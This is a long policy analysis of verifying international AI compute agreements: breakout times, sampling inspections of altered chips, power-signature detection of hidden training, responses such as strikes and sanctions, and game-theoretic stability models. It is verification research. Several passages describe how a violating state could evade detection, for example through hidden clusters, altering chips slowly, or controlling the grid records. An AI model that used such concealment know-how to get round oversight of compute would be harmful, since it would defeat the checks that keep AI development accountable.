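Developers reduce this risk by testing their methods on smaller runs first. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a long and expensive run. If an agreement allowed runs up to 10^24 FLOP, a state could legally test many of its methods before a breakout, but it could not be sure that they would work on a run a hundred times larger. The first attempt at 10^26 FLOP would therefore be riskier for a state that had never trained at that size than for one whose companies had done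 so before the agreement.

### Later training and existing models

The main run, called pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. These later stages can take a long time even when they use little computation.

*EngGPT2* describes a small model whose pre-training took 23 days. The later stages took about 18 more, although they used only about 3% as many operations as pre-training. The final stage took around ten days on at most 64 chips, with utilisation well below 10%. Dividing the later stages' FLOP by the full cluster's speed would have missed nearly all of those 18 days.

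Utilisation is this low partly because, in reinforcement learning, the model must produce answers before the system can grade them and train on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of reinforcement learning depends on the supply of completed answers as well as on how fast the chips can train. A state could shorten the wait by using more chips to produce answers, but some tasks, such as long programming jobs, take time no matter how many chips are available.

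The stages after pre-training give other countries extra time before the model becomes dangerous, but less opportunity to stop it, because the state can copy the pre-trained model and finish the work on a smaller cluster elsewhere. Rahman also considers pre-training the hardest stage for a violator and the later stages relatively easy. A cautious estimate of breakout time therefore leaves out the later stages.

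A state that already has a capable model can skip pre-training. At 40% utilisation, reaching the limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for further training takes about 2,900 chip-days, or three days on 1,000 H100s. If the state had to unlock its chips one by one, the training would take 34 days at five chips a day, 11 days at 50, and between three and four days at 500.

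## How soon others would notice

A safeguard's delay helps other countries only once they know about the breakout. In the earlier example, a state needs eight months to defeat the safeguards and two for the forbidden run, and others need four months to stop it. If they are sure of the violation after two months, they have eight months left, twice as long as they need. If they are sure only after seven, they have three months left, one fewer than they need.

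Warning signs could appear when researchers look for a way to defeat the safeguard, when technicians alter or remove chips, when chips stop renewing licences or sending reports, when the run changes a data centre's power use, and when the state builds a new site. The earliest signs leave the most time to respond but are the weakest evidence of a breakout.

### Research on defeating the safeguard

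A team looking for a flaw needs few resources that outsiders would notice, but few people are qualified to join it. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* thought perhaps a handful of US groups did very good research on attacking hardware, and that they all knew each other. The same academic put the American field at 100 to 200 people, including graduate students. Another counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. Inspectors might therefore be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give each of them a safe way to report a violation.

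Such a report would come before the state had altered any chips, so it would add to the time available. It would rarely justify more than closer inspection, because the same research can be legal and defensive. The signal will also weaken if AI does much of the search for flaws and fewer specialists need to know about the work.

### Altered and missing chips

Altered chips are the earliest evidence that inspectors can look for directly. They don't have to examine every chip, only enough to be likely to come across an altered one. Suppose they examine a randomly chosen share p of the fleet, and the state has altered n chips. Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

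chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000 and the state has altered 1,000 chips, the chance that they examine at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. At that rate, they would examine about 2,000 chips from China's stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

With repeated inspections, this probability gives an expected detection time. If each inspection succeeds with probability q and inspectors draw a new sample every time, they need 1/q inspections on average.

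| Altered chips | Chance per inspection | Average inspections needed | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10.5 | 30 |
| 300 | 26% | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 | 1 |

With monthly inspections, a state that had altered 1,000 chips would go unnoticed for about 1.1 months on average. The wait for the next inspection averages half a month, and the chance that this inspection misses the altered chips adds 0.6 months.

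Frequent inspections matter more than large samples for detecting a fleet-wide break. If the state has altered 100,000 chips, a monthly inspection is practically certain to find one, but the average wait for that inspection is half a month, and the state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Examining 67 chips every day instead of 2,000 every month takes the same amount of work and has a 96% chance of finding an altered chip on the first day.

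With a chip-by-chip break, the number of altered chips grows as the state works. Suppose inspectors examine a share r of the fleet each day and the state alters u chips a day. By day t, the inspectors can expect to have found r × u × t² ÷ 2 altered chips, and the average time until they find the first is √(π ÷ (2 × r × u)). The table assumes that they examine one chip in 1,000 each month, spread evenly over the month.

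| Chips altered per day | Average time until inspectors find one | Run of 10^24 FLOP finishes | Run of 10^26 FLOP finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 days | 11 days | 108 days |
| 50 | 31 days | 34 days | 342 days |

Making the chips harder to alter lengthens the time to detection and the run by the same factor. Inspectors would still find the larger run about 9% of the way through its duration, but they would then have 311 days before it finished instead of 98. For the smaller run, they would typically find the first altered chip only days before the end.

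Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, was the first to work out this kind of sampling for AI chips. An inspector would check a chip's serial number, read its activity log and look for signs of tampering. Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips would require 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

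In Shavit's estimate, inspectors have up to 30 days after a forbidden run ends to find it, which is too late to prevent a breakout. To catch a run earlier, Shavit suggests looking for runs that have used only a fraction of the forbidden amount of computation. The number of samples needed rises roughly in proportion as that fraction shrinks, so looking for runs a quarter of the size would take about 930 inspectors.

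These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the 63% chance in the first example falls to 39%. If a software flaw lets the state defeat the safeguard without leaving a trace, examining more chips doesn't help.

A missing chip is weaker evidence than an altered one, because chips also disappear for innocent reasons. Owners scrap broken ones, lose track of others in repairs and make mistakes in their records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their lives, from manufacture to destruction. These checks would at least show how many chips are usually missing.

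Suppose that one chip in 1,000 is missing for innocent reasons. Inspectors who check a sample of 2,000 chips each month would then find two missing on average, and three or more in about a third of months. If a state with 2 million chips diverted 1,000 of them, the average would rise only to three, and inspectors might need many months to be sure it had changed. If the state diverted 20,000, the average would rise to 22, and inspectors would notice at once.

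The innocent losses in this example add up to 2,000 chips. A state that secretly had all of them could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days but would need four years for one of 10^26. Counting chips can therefore protect a high limit on training much better than a low one.

### Licences and reports that stop

If 100,000 chips miss a licence renewal or a usage report on the same day, the authority expecting it knows at once that something has happened. The delay before it notices is at most the interval between renewals or reports plus any grace period, so requiring reports weekly instead of monthly would cut the maximum delay by about three weeks.

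A single chip that stops reporting has probably just failed, and a data centre that stops may have lost its connection. To check, an agreement can require the owner to admit inspectors within a few days and count a refusal as a violation in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors may already treat a refusal as a sign of a real violation, and Shavit likens this kind of refusal to a company refusing a financial audit.

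Missing reports mainly reveal a state that no longer minds being noticed. A state that still wants to appear compliant will keep sending reports, so inspectors have to compare them with evidence that the state doesn't control.

### Unusual power use

Electricity use is one source of such evidence. During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A data centre that is only answering users' requests has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the training rhythm using a meter, outside the operator's control, on the site's power supply.

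In simulations, five minutes of readings detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs even against the strongest concealment tested. This is much faster than sampling chips once a month. If it worked as well in practice, inspectors would usually have a warning on the second day of a 29-day run.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other work with a rhythm similar to training also sets off their detector. The detector can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, so it is most useful in a data centre that has declared that it does no training. Elsewhere, inspectors would have to compare the electricity used with the amount the declared work should need.

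### Undeclared facilities

If the state moves its chips to an undeclared site, other countries may notice the site itself. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Even the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so other countries could learn of a site that size well before the run began.

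Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips covers about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

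The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source project, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 292 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and three days for 10^24.

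Sales records can show how much capacity is left to find. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It matched 15% to particular sites, but it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

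Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Such a cluster, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, whereas most businesses use far less power at night. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady in a typical month.

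A cluster that shares a meter with a larger customer doesn't stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years would need about 130 such clusters, and that the United States has about 235,000 places that could hold one. By the same sampling formula, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years if they made about 2,650 visits a year, or 6,750 if they didn't know the size of the clusters. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

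A 95% chance over two years means that inspectors would typically find the first cluster after about eight months, with 16 months of the run left. If they had only a 50% chance of spotting a cluster at a site they visited, they would need twice as many visits. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. Catching it would take about 40,000 visits a year if the size of the clusters was unknown.

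Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this took several thousand sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility reduced the theft by more than 80% with smart meters and better analysis. In Russia, finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine reportedly takes several weeks to several months.

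In all these cases the utility wanted to find the hidden load. Parshall's estimates likewise assume that inspectors can trust the measurements, as a government usually can on its own territory. The estimates are much less applicable to a state that breaks an agreement itself, since it may control the grid, the records and access to the buildings. Foreign governments would then depend more on satellites, intelligence and people willing to talk.

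### Combining the evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

Inspectors have to check that declared work is what the owner says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden clusters exist. A state will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they have a 95% chance of detecting undeclared training in known data centres but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the state will use a hidden one, and the chance of catching it will be only 20%. A second way of finding hidden sites would then help more than a better power meter at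 known ones.

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. By the sampling formula, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is 95%, and the first report comes after four months on average. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. These figures are too optimistic if the state chooses loyal staff and watches them closely. The number of people who need to know will also fall as AI does more of the work.

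The technical layers could detect violations faster, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement made soon would therefore rely heavily on people.

### Open and secret breakouts

An open breakout needs no detecting, so others have the whole of the remaining breakout time in which to act.

In a secret breakout, detection may take most of the run or longer. In the 29-day run described earlier, on 100,000 chips after a fleet-wide break, inspectors who visit once a month would find an altered chip after 15 days on average. If a laboratory then needs two weeks to confirm the finding, others become certain on the day the run ends. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes detection this late as giving "information, not a warning".

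Hiding can also slow the state down, which partly makes up for the later warning. But once others have found the violation, the state has less reason to hide and can work faster. Suppose it has been secretly altering 50 chips a day and inspectors find an altered chip on day 31. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take another 311 days. If the state can now alter 500 chips a day, the run would take about 105 more days. Governments should estimate the time they have left from the pace the state could reach in the open.

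### False alarms and the standard of proof

Monitoring many sites continuously produces many false alarms. The five-minute power test by Kimpson and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so running it continuously would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Their full-day test reduces the rate to 0.1%. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so testing all of them daily would still produce about one false alarm every two days.

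False alarms are a far worse problem for a whole power grid. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and Parshall calculates that one false alarm per line per day would add up to six million a month. Reducing that to one a month would require a rate six million times lower. Some of Parshall's detectors also gave several times as many false alarms as intended, because ordinary electricity use changed from week to week.

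An alarm from even a good test is weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose a test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm in 1% of honest cases, and that one state in 1,000 is cheating at any given time. After one alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is only 8%. If a second, independent test also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 89%, and after a third, to 99.9%. If each test takes a month, a government that waits for the near certainty of a third alarm loses two months of its margin compared with one that acts on the first.

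How much certainty to require is a political decision. Daley cites the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, because opponents of an agreement can present every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Closer inspection would reduce the doubt but also reveal more military and commercial secrets, so the inspected state might refuse it.

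*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a series of steps for unclear findings. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more access than usual. If each step took two weeks, the process would take six weeks, longer than the 29-day run. In serious cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off the chips in question during the investigation. This pause would stop the run at declared sites, and it requires less proof than a punishment because the state can resume its work if the alarm was false.

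The required chance of detection also depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections: a rational state cheats only if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 50% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a state if the gain equals the penalty, but inspectors need a 90% chance if a forbidden model is worth nine times the penalty. In a breakout, inspectors must also catch the state early enough for others to stop the training run, since a state that finishes first may keep the gain even after it is caught.

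## What others could do in the time gained

Once other countries know about a breakout, they can pressure the state, cut off its supplies, attack its data centres or resume their own training. Some of these responses take days and others take years.

### Complaints, inspections and sanctions

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines because AI violations could progress quickly. A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unconvincing, the agreement's Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the accused state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. If the complaint came at the start of a 29-day run, inspectors could arrive with about three weeks left.

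That schedule assumes the Council decides at once. The draft's articles on disputes and inspections give the Council no deadline, and it can order an inspection only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

The other could still act alone. When a state has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, the draft lets it take "protective actions" without the Council's approval. Outside emergencies, it should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or disable them with military force. It has to state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

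The gentler steps are much too slow to stop a training run. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and the deal that lifted most of them came in July 2015. United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq began in 1991, and the United States and Britain bombed the country seven years later, after it obstructed the inspectors. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of sanctions. The prospect of sanctions may deter a government from breaking out, but a government that has already started can finish its training run long before sanctions do much harm.

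### Withholding chips, parts and licences

A coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies could stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to a violator. MIRI expects the violator's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. At the failure rate Meta reported, and with no repairs, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1.4% of its chips during a 29-day run and about 17.5% over a year. An embargo would therefore make a later, larger run harder but would barely affect a run already in progress.

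Refusing to renew operating licences would work faster, but only on chips whose safeguards still hold, so it would achieve nothing after a fleet-wide break. If the state has to unlock chips one by one, a refusal could stop most of its chips. At 500 chips a day, inspectors in the earlier example find an altered chip after ten days on average, when the state has unlocked 5,000. If the state owns 2 million chips, the other 99.75% would stop when their current licences ran out, including those that run ordinary AI services.

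Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. Either measure would allow a faster response than any embargo. But a rival could also use a kill switch as a weapon when no violation had occurred, so governments would have good reason to refuse it.

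### Attacking data centres

Governments have sabotaged or bombed nuclear programmes several times. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran nine days after it began. Once someone has identified a data centre, a strike could probably follow within days or weeks of a decision to attack, since the target is large and easy to find.

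The best evidence on how long the effects of such a strike last comes from the 2026 war. In early March, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, damaging buildings and cutting their power, and fire suppression then caused water damage. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two data centres were damaged in the UAE. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that six months later Amazon's Bahrain sites were still effectively offline. Amazon had also given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones.

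A state in the middle of a forbidden run would work harder than Amazon did to get its chips running again, so six months may overstate the delay. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions, and a state could likewise restore a partly trained model from a backup elsewhere. The time a strike gains therefore depends on whether the state has another site where it can continue the run.

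If it doesn't, it has to build, which takes at least four months, judging by past builds. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and the one-year figure is for a planned site. A smaller cluster in an existing building could be ready sooner, but Epoch AI assumes that about 150 days usually pass between finishing a roof and starting operations, because builders still have to fit out the interior and install and connect the servers. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, so other countries would have a good chance of seeing the work and attacking again.

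Suppose a strike destroys a cluster of 100,000 chips on day 20 of a 29-day run, and the state has saved its progress elsewhere. If rebuilding took four months, the state would finish around day 150, provided it could find another 100,000 chips. It might finish within two weeks of the strike if it had a second data centre of the same size ready. China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents would fill twenty such clusters, so an attacker might have to hit many sites at once.

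Strikes are more effective when a safeguard must be broken chip by chip, because the state can't simply move the run to other chips. If it unlocks 500 chips a day, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 108 days. If a strike on day 80 destroys all 40,000 chips unlocked so far but spares the laboratory and the saved progress, the state needs another 72 days and finishes on day 152. After a fleet-wide break, the same strike might delay the run by only a few days.

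Sabotage could gain time with less risk of war. An attacker who secretly corrupted the training might force the state to repeat weeks of work. But agents or hackers would probably need access to the cluster beforehand, and they could not be sure of having it when the breakout began.

### Resuming one's own training

A country that had paused AI development could also restart it to keep the violator from gaining a decisive lead. This requires no attack and no one else's consent. In Gan's model, the leading country keeps its lead if it can detect the violation and restart before the follower catches up, which would take twelve months from the start of the pause. If detection takes two months and restarting takes one, the leader has nine months to spare. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, leaving only 1.4 months to spare.

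Slow restarts also shorten the period for which an agreement is worth keeping. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9 if they can restart at once, until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. A government could restart faster by keeping a research team and a large cluster ready, but that would shorten its own breakout time and look like preparation for cheating.

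Finke uses data-centre build times to decide how much warning the others need. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a facility to house them. Finke recommends a four-month notice period so that members can leave the agreement before that facility is ready. The twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues serve a different purpose, because the departing state would have to hand over or disable its AI clusters during that time.

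Resuming training does not stop the violator, and it brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A government might therefore threaten to resume and then decide against it. In Gan's example, resuming recovers half of a strategic prize worth 4, and the government has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so it gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It loses 0.8, made up of 0.6 for development and 0.2 for the added risk of catastrophe. The gain is larger than the loss, so the threat is credible.

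The same threat is less credible when racing is more dangerous. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the gain falls to 0.4, which doesn't cover the development cost. Gan uses the risks in the scenario behind the model and finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause.

### Responses against a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes, unlike Iraq and Iran, whose programmes Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for military action. In their draft agreement, they ask members not to treat measured protective actions as acts of aggression, but a nuclear power that had just broken the agreement would be unlikely to honour that clause if its territory were bombed.

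MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors will be too attracted by the prize to be deterred, and that other countries must actively stop them, even if they are superpowers. It compares this task to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These examples show that enemies can cooperate against a common threat. But none of the seven coalitions it lists fought an opponent with nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about whether a government would bomb data centres in China or the United States.

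| Response | Time to take effect | Likely effect on the run | Use against a nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Years | None | Possible, but the Security Council can't act |
| Chip embargo | Years | Very small | Possible if the other suppliers agree |
| Refusing licences | Until current licences expire | Large if chips need unlocking one by one, otherwise none | Possible if the state accepted such licences |
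| Sabotage | Uncertain | Days to months of lost work | Possible, with some risk of escalation |
| Strikes | Days to weeks | Months of delay if the state has no spare site | Risk of nuclear war |
| Resuming training | Weeks to months | None, but limits the violator's lead | Possible |

Data centres in third countries are an exception, because others could seize or attack them without entering the owner's territory. Iran did this to an American company, although the two countries were already at war. For data centres at home, Finke assumes the pessimistic case, in which members can't switch off one another's chips and great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. Resuming training is then the most dependable response, and nuclear powers need an agreement that neither would want to break even if the other could respond only by racing too.

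### Aarne and Petrie's test of stability

Aarne and Petrie model that situation with two rival states that have agreed to limit AI. Either can cheat in secret, and once it is caught, the other abandons the limits too. The model has three variables:

- U(W) is the value to a state of winning the AI race. The value of continued cooperation is 1, so a U(W) of 1.5 means that winning is worth one and a half times as much.
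- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of zero. The expected value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Cooperation is stable if this is less than the value of continuing to cooperate:

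U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Since 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35 and 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%. They think verification could detect cheating quickly enough to make such good odds unlikely.

They base the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They also expect the risk to be higher in an uncontrolled race and want to include lesser catastrophes. But the relevant figure for the model is the one governments believe, and a government that wants to race may believe a lower one.

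The assumed value of winning, U(W), is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They use 1.5, assuming that states are fairly content with what they have. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a state would still cooperate.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) 5% | P(doom) 10% | P(doom) 25% | P(doom) 40% |
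|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Any | Any |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 89% | Any |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 44% | 56% |

Two equal states would each have a 50% chance of winning a race they started together. At a U(W) of 3 and a P(doom) of 10%, either would do better to race, even without a head start. The incentive to race can also keep unequal states from signing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning and a U(W) of 1.5 would sign only if it put P(doom) above about 17%, unless the weaker state offered concessions that made cooperation worth more.

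"Any" in the table means that cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie say that this happens when P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but the threshold should be 1 − 1/U(W), because their inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1 when P(W|D) is 1.

The two versions give the same threshold only when U(W) is 2. At a U(W) of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the paper's is 67%, so the paper understates how stable cooperation is. At a U(W) of 3, the correct threshold is 67% and the paper's is 33%. A state with a U(W) of 3, a P(doom) of 40% and a 90% chance of winning should cooperate according to the paper's threshold, but cheating would be worth 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 to it. The error doesn't affect the 74% result.

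Even the corrected threshold is too reassuring because, as Aarne and Petrie themselves point out, a state with a very large lead could use some of it to proceed more carefully. That would lower P(doom) until cheating was in the state's interest again.

### How a safeguard can slow the responder

Breakout time and detection time enter the model through P(W|D). If others detect cheating at once and can respond at once, the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50%. A long head start pushes it higher. Aarne and Petrie give no formula for this, but the head start itself is simple to calculate:

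head start = detection time + rival's restart time − violator's time to defeat the safeguards

The time to detection and the time the violator spends working on the chips both start at the first prohibited step, such as altering a chip. A safeguard that delays only the violator shortens the violator's head start by the full delay. But if the rival's chips have the same safeguard, it may delay the rival's restart by more than it delays the violator.

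Suppose the violator has already found a method of breaking the safeguard in secret and needs three months to apply it. The other state discovers this after two months. If its own chips have the same safeguard, it needs six months to find a method and three more to apply it. If its chips are unrestricted, it can restart in half a month. Suppose also that a state's chance of winning rises evenly from 50% with no head start to 100% with a head start of twelve months.

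| Type of agreement | Head start | Violator's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only, with no limits built into the chips | 2 + 0.5 − 0 = 2.5 months | 60% |
| Limits built into everyone's chips | 2 + 9 − 3 = 8 months | 83% |
| Limits that the other state can lift quickly | 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 months | 48% |

With Aarne and Petrie's limit of 74%, the violator can have a head start of up to 5.8 months before cheating becomes worthwhile. In this example, verification alone passes the test and limits on everyone's chips fail it. The paper's surprising result is that an agreement that only verifies what states do may be more stable than one that physically prevents violations, because everyone else can respond immediately.

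Enforced limits have another weakness in the designs that Aarne and Petrie consider. The chips would follow rules that expire unless an approved group of states signs an update. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign. Its refusal would block any change that released its rivals from the limits, and might even shut their chips down when the rules expired. Letting any single member extend the current rules would prevent the shutdown, but it would also let a state keep the old rules on some of its chips after everyone had agreed on stricter ones.

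The last row of the table suggests that it would be better to let the victims of a violation quickly lift the limits on their own chips. If any state could do this alone, the safeguard would be pointless. In an agreement between only two powers, the other key-holder would be the violator. Third countries that both powers trusted to judge the evidence would therefore have to release the limits, and they would need to decide within weeks.

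The result also depends on what the others plan to do. A government that plans to bomb the data centre or refuse licences doesn't need unrestricted AI chips, so limits on everyone's chips give it more time without weakening its response. The case for verification alone is strongest between nuclear powers, which can do little except race too.

### When a brief violation is enough

Aarne and Petrie also describe a case that reverses their result. If a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe before others could respond, an agreement that relied on verification alone would be unstable and dangerous. Chips with enforced limits would at least make the violator spend time unlocking them.

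They consider this implausible at present, because verification close to real time would leave only hours for the decisive step. But inspectors may need weeks to be certain of a violation, so a violation that became decisive within a month would be fast enough. If a one-month head start guaranteed victory in the example above, cheating would be worthwhile once the head start exceeded about two weeks, and detection and restart together take two and a half months, far longer than that.

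Forethought warns of a one-week path to superintelligence, which would be an even more extreme case. Verification alone therefore looks better early in an agreement, when AI still needs months of human work to improve, than later, when AI could do most of that work itself.

If an agreement based on verification collapses, every member has large numbers of unrestricted chips and can start racing immediately. Aarne and Petrie point out that this may raise P(doom) and so make cheating less attractive. That is a poor reason to prefer such an agreement, because the added stability comes only from making a collapse more dangerous.

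### Testing the model's assumptions

An agreement would involve more than two states. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. With more rivals, winning is also worth more relative to each state's share. Suppose that states value resources in proportion to their amount and P(doom) is 10%. With two equal states, U(W) is 2, each has a 50% chance of winning an even race, and cheating is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 56%. With three equal states, U(W) is 3, each has a 33% chance, and the threshold is 37%. The advantage a state needs for cheating to be worthwhile therefore falls from about six percentage points to about four.

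The model also treats outcomes as all or nothing. Aarne and Petrie answer that a partial victory equals some chance of a complete one, which is reasonable for a state that weighs risks by their average result. The model's assumption that states either comply or cheat completely is harder to accept. A state might refuse one inspection or study ways of defeating the safeguards, and no government would restart a dangerous race over either. A violator could exploit this reluctance by taking many small steps, each too minor to trigger a response.

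The assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe matters most. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing has a value of L instead of zero, the condition for stability becomes:

(1 − P(doom)) × (P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L) < 1

In their example, raising L from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit on P(W|D) from 74% to 61%. At L = 0.75, the limit is 48%, and equal states would race even without a head start.

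A state that finds losing tolerable may also choose not to respond. Suppose that L is 0.5, U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) is 40% and the violator has a 70% chance of winning. Racing would be worth 0.6 × (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.48 to the other state. Giving in would be worth 0.5 if the violator can develop AI safely when nobody is racing it, so the violator could expect to win unopposed. In the original model, a 40% risk should make cheating pointless at this U(W), but here it deters the other state from responding.

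Gan's game avoids this assumption by giving each outcome its own value. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a successful breakout 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other advances 0.6. Cooperation can be stable even though losing, while bad, is not as bad as catastrophe. Compared with cooperating, a country gains 0.7 if it breaks out successfully and loses 1.5 if the other finds out in time and restarts, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

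That figure applies only to a government that weighs the odds the way the game assumes. If a government broke out anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

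## Why the delay shrinks while an agreement lasts

Even if a safeguard stays as strong as it was when an agreement began, it will provide less delay each year. Developers learn to train the same model with fewer operations, countries acquire more chips, and companies release better models that a violator can start from. Factories outside the agreement keep making chips without safeguards. AI that finds flaws faster would also weaken the safeguard itself.

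### Better algorithms

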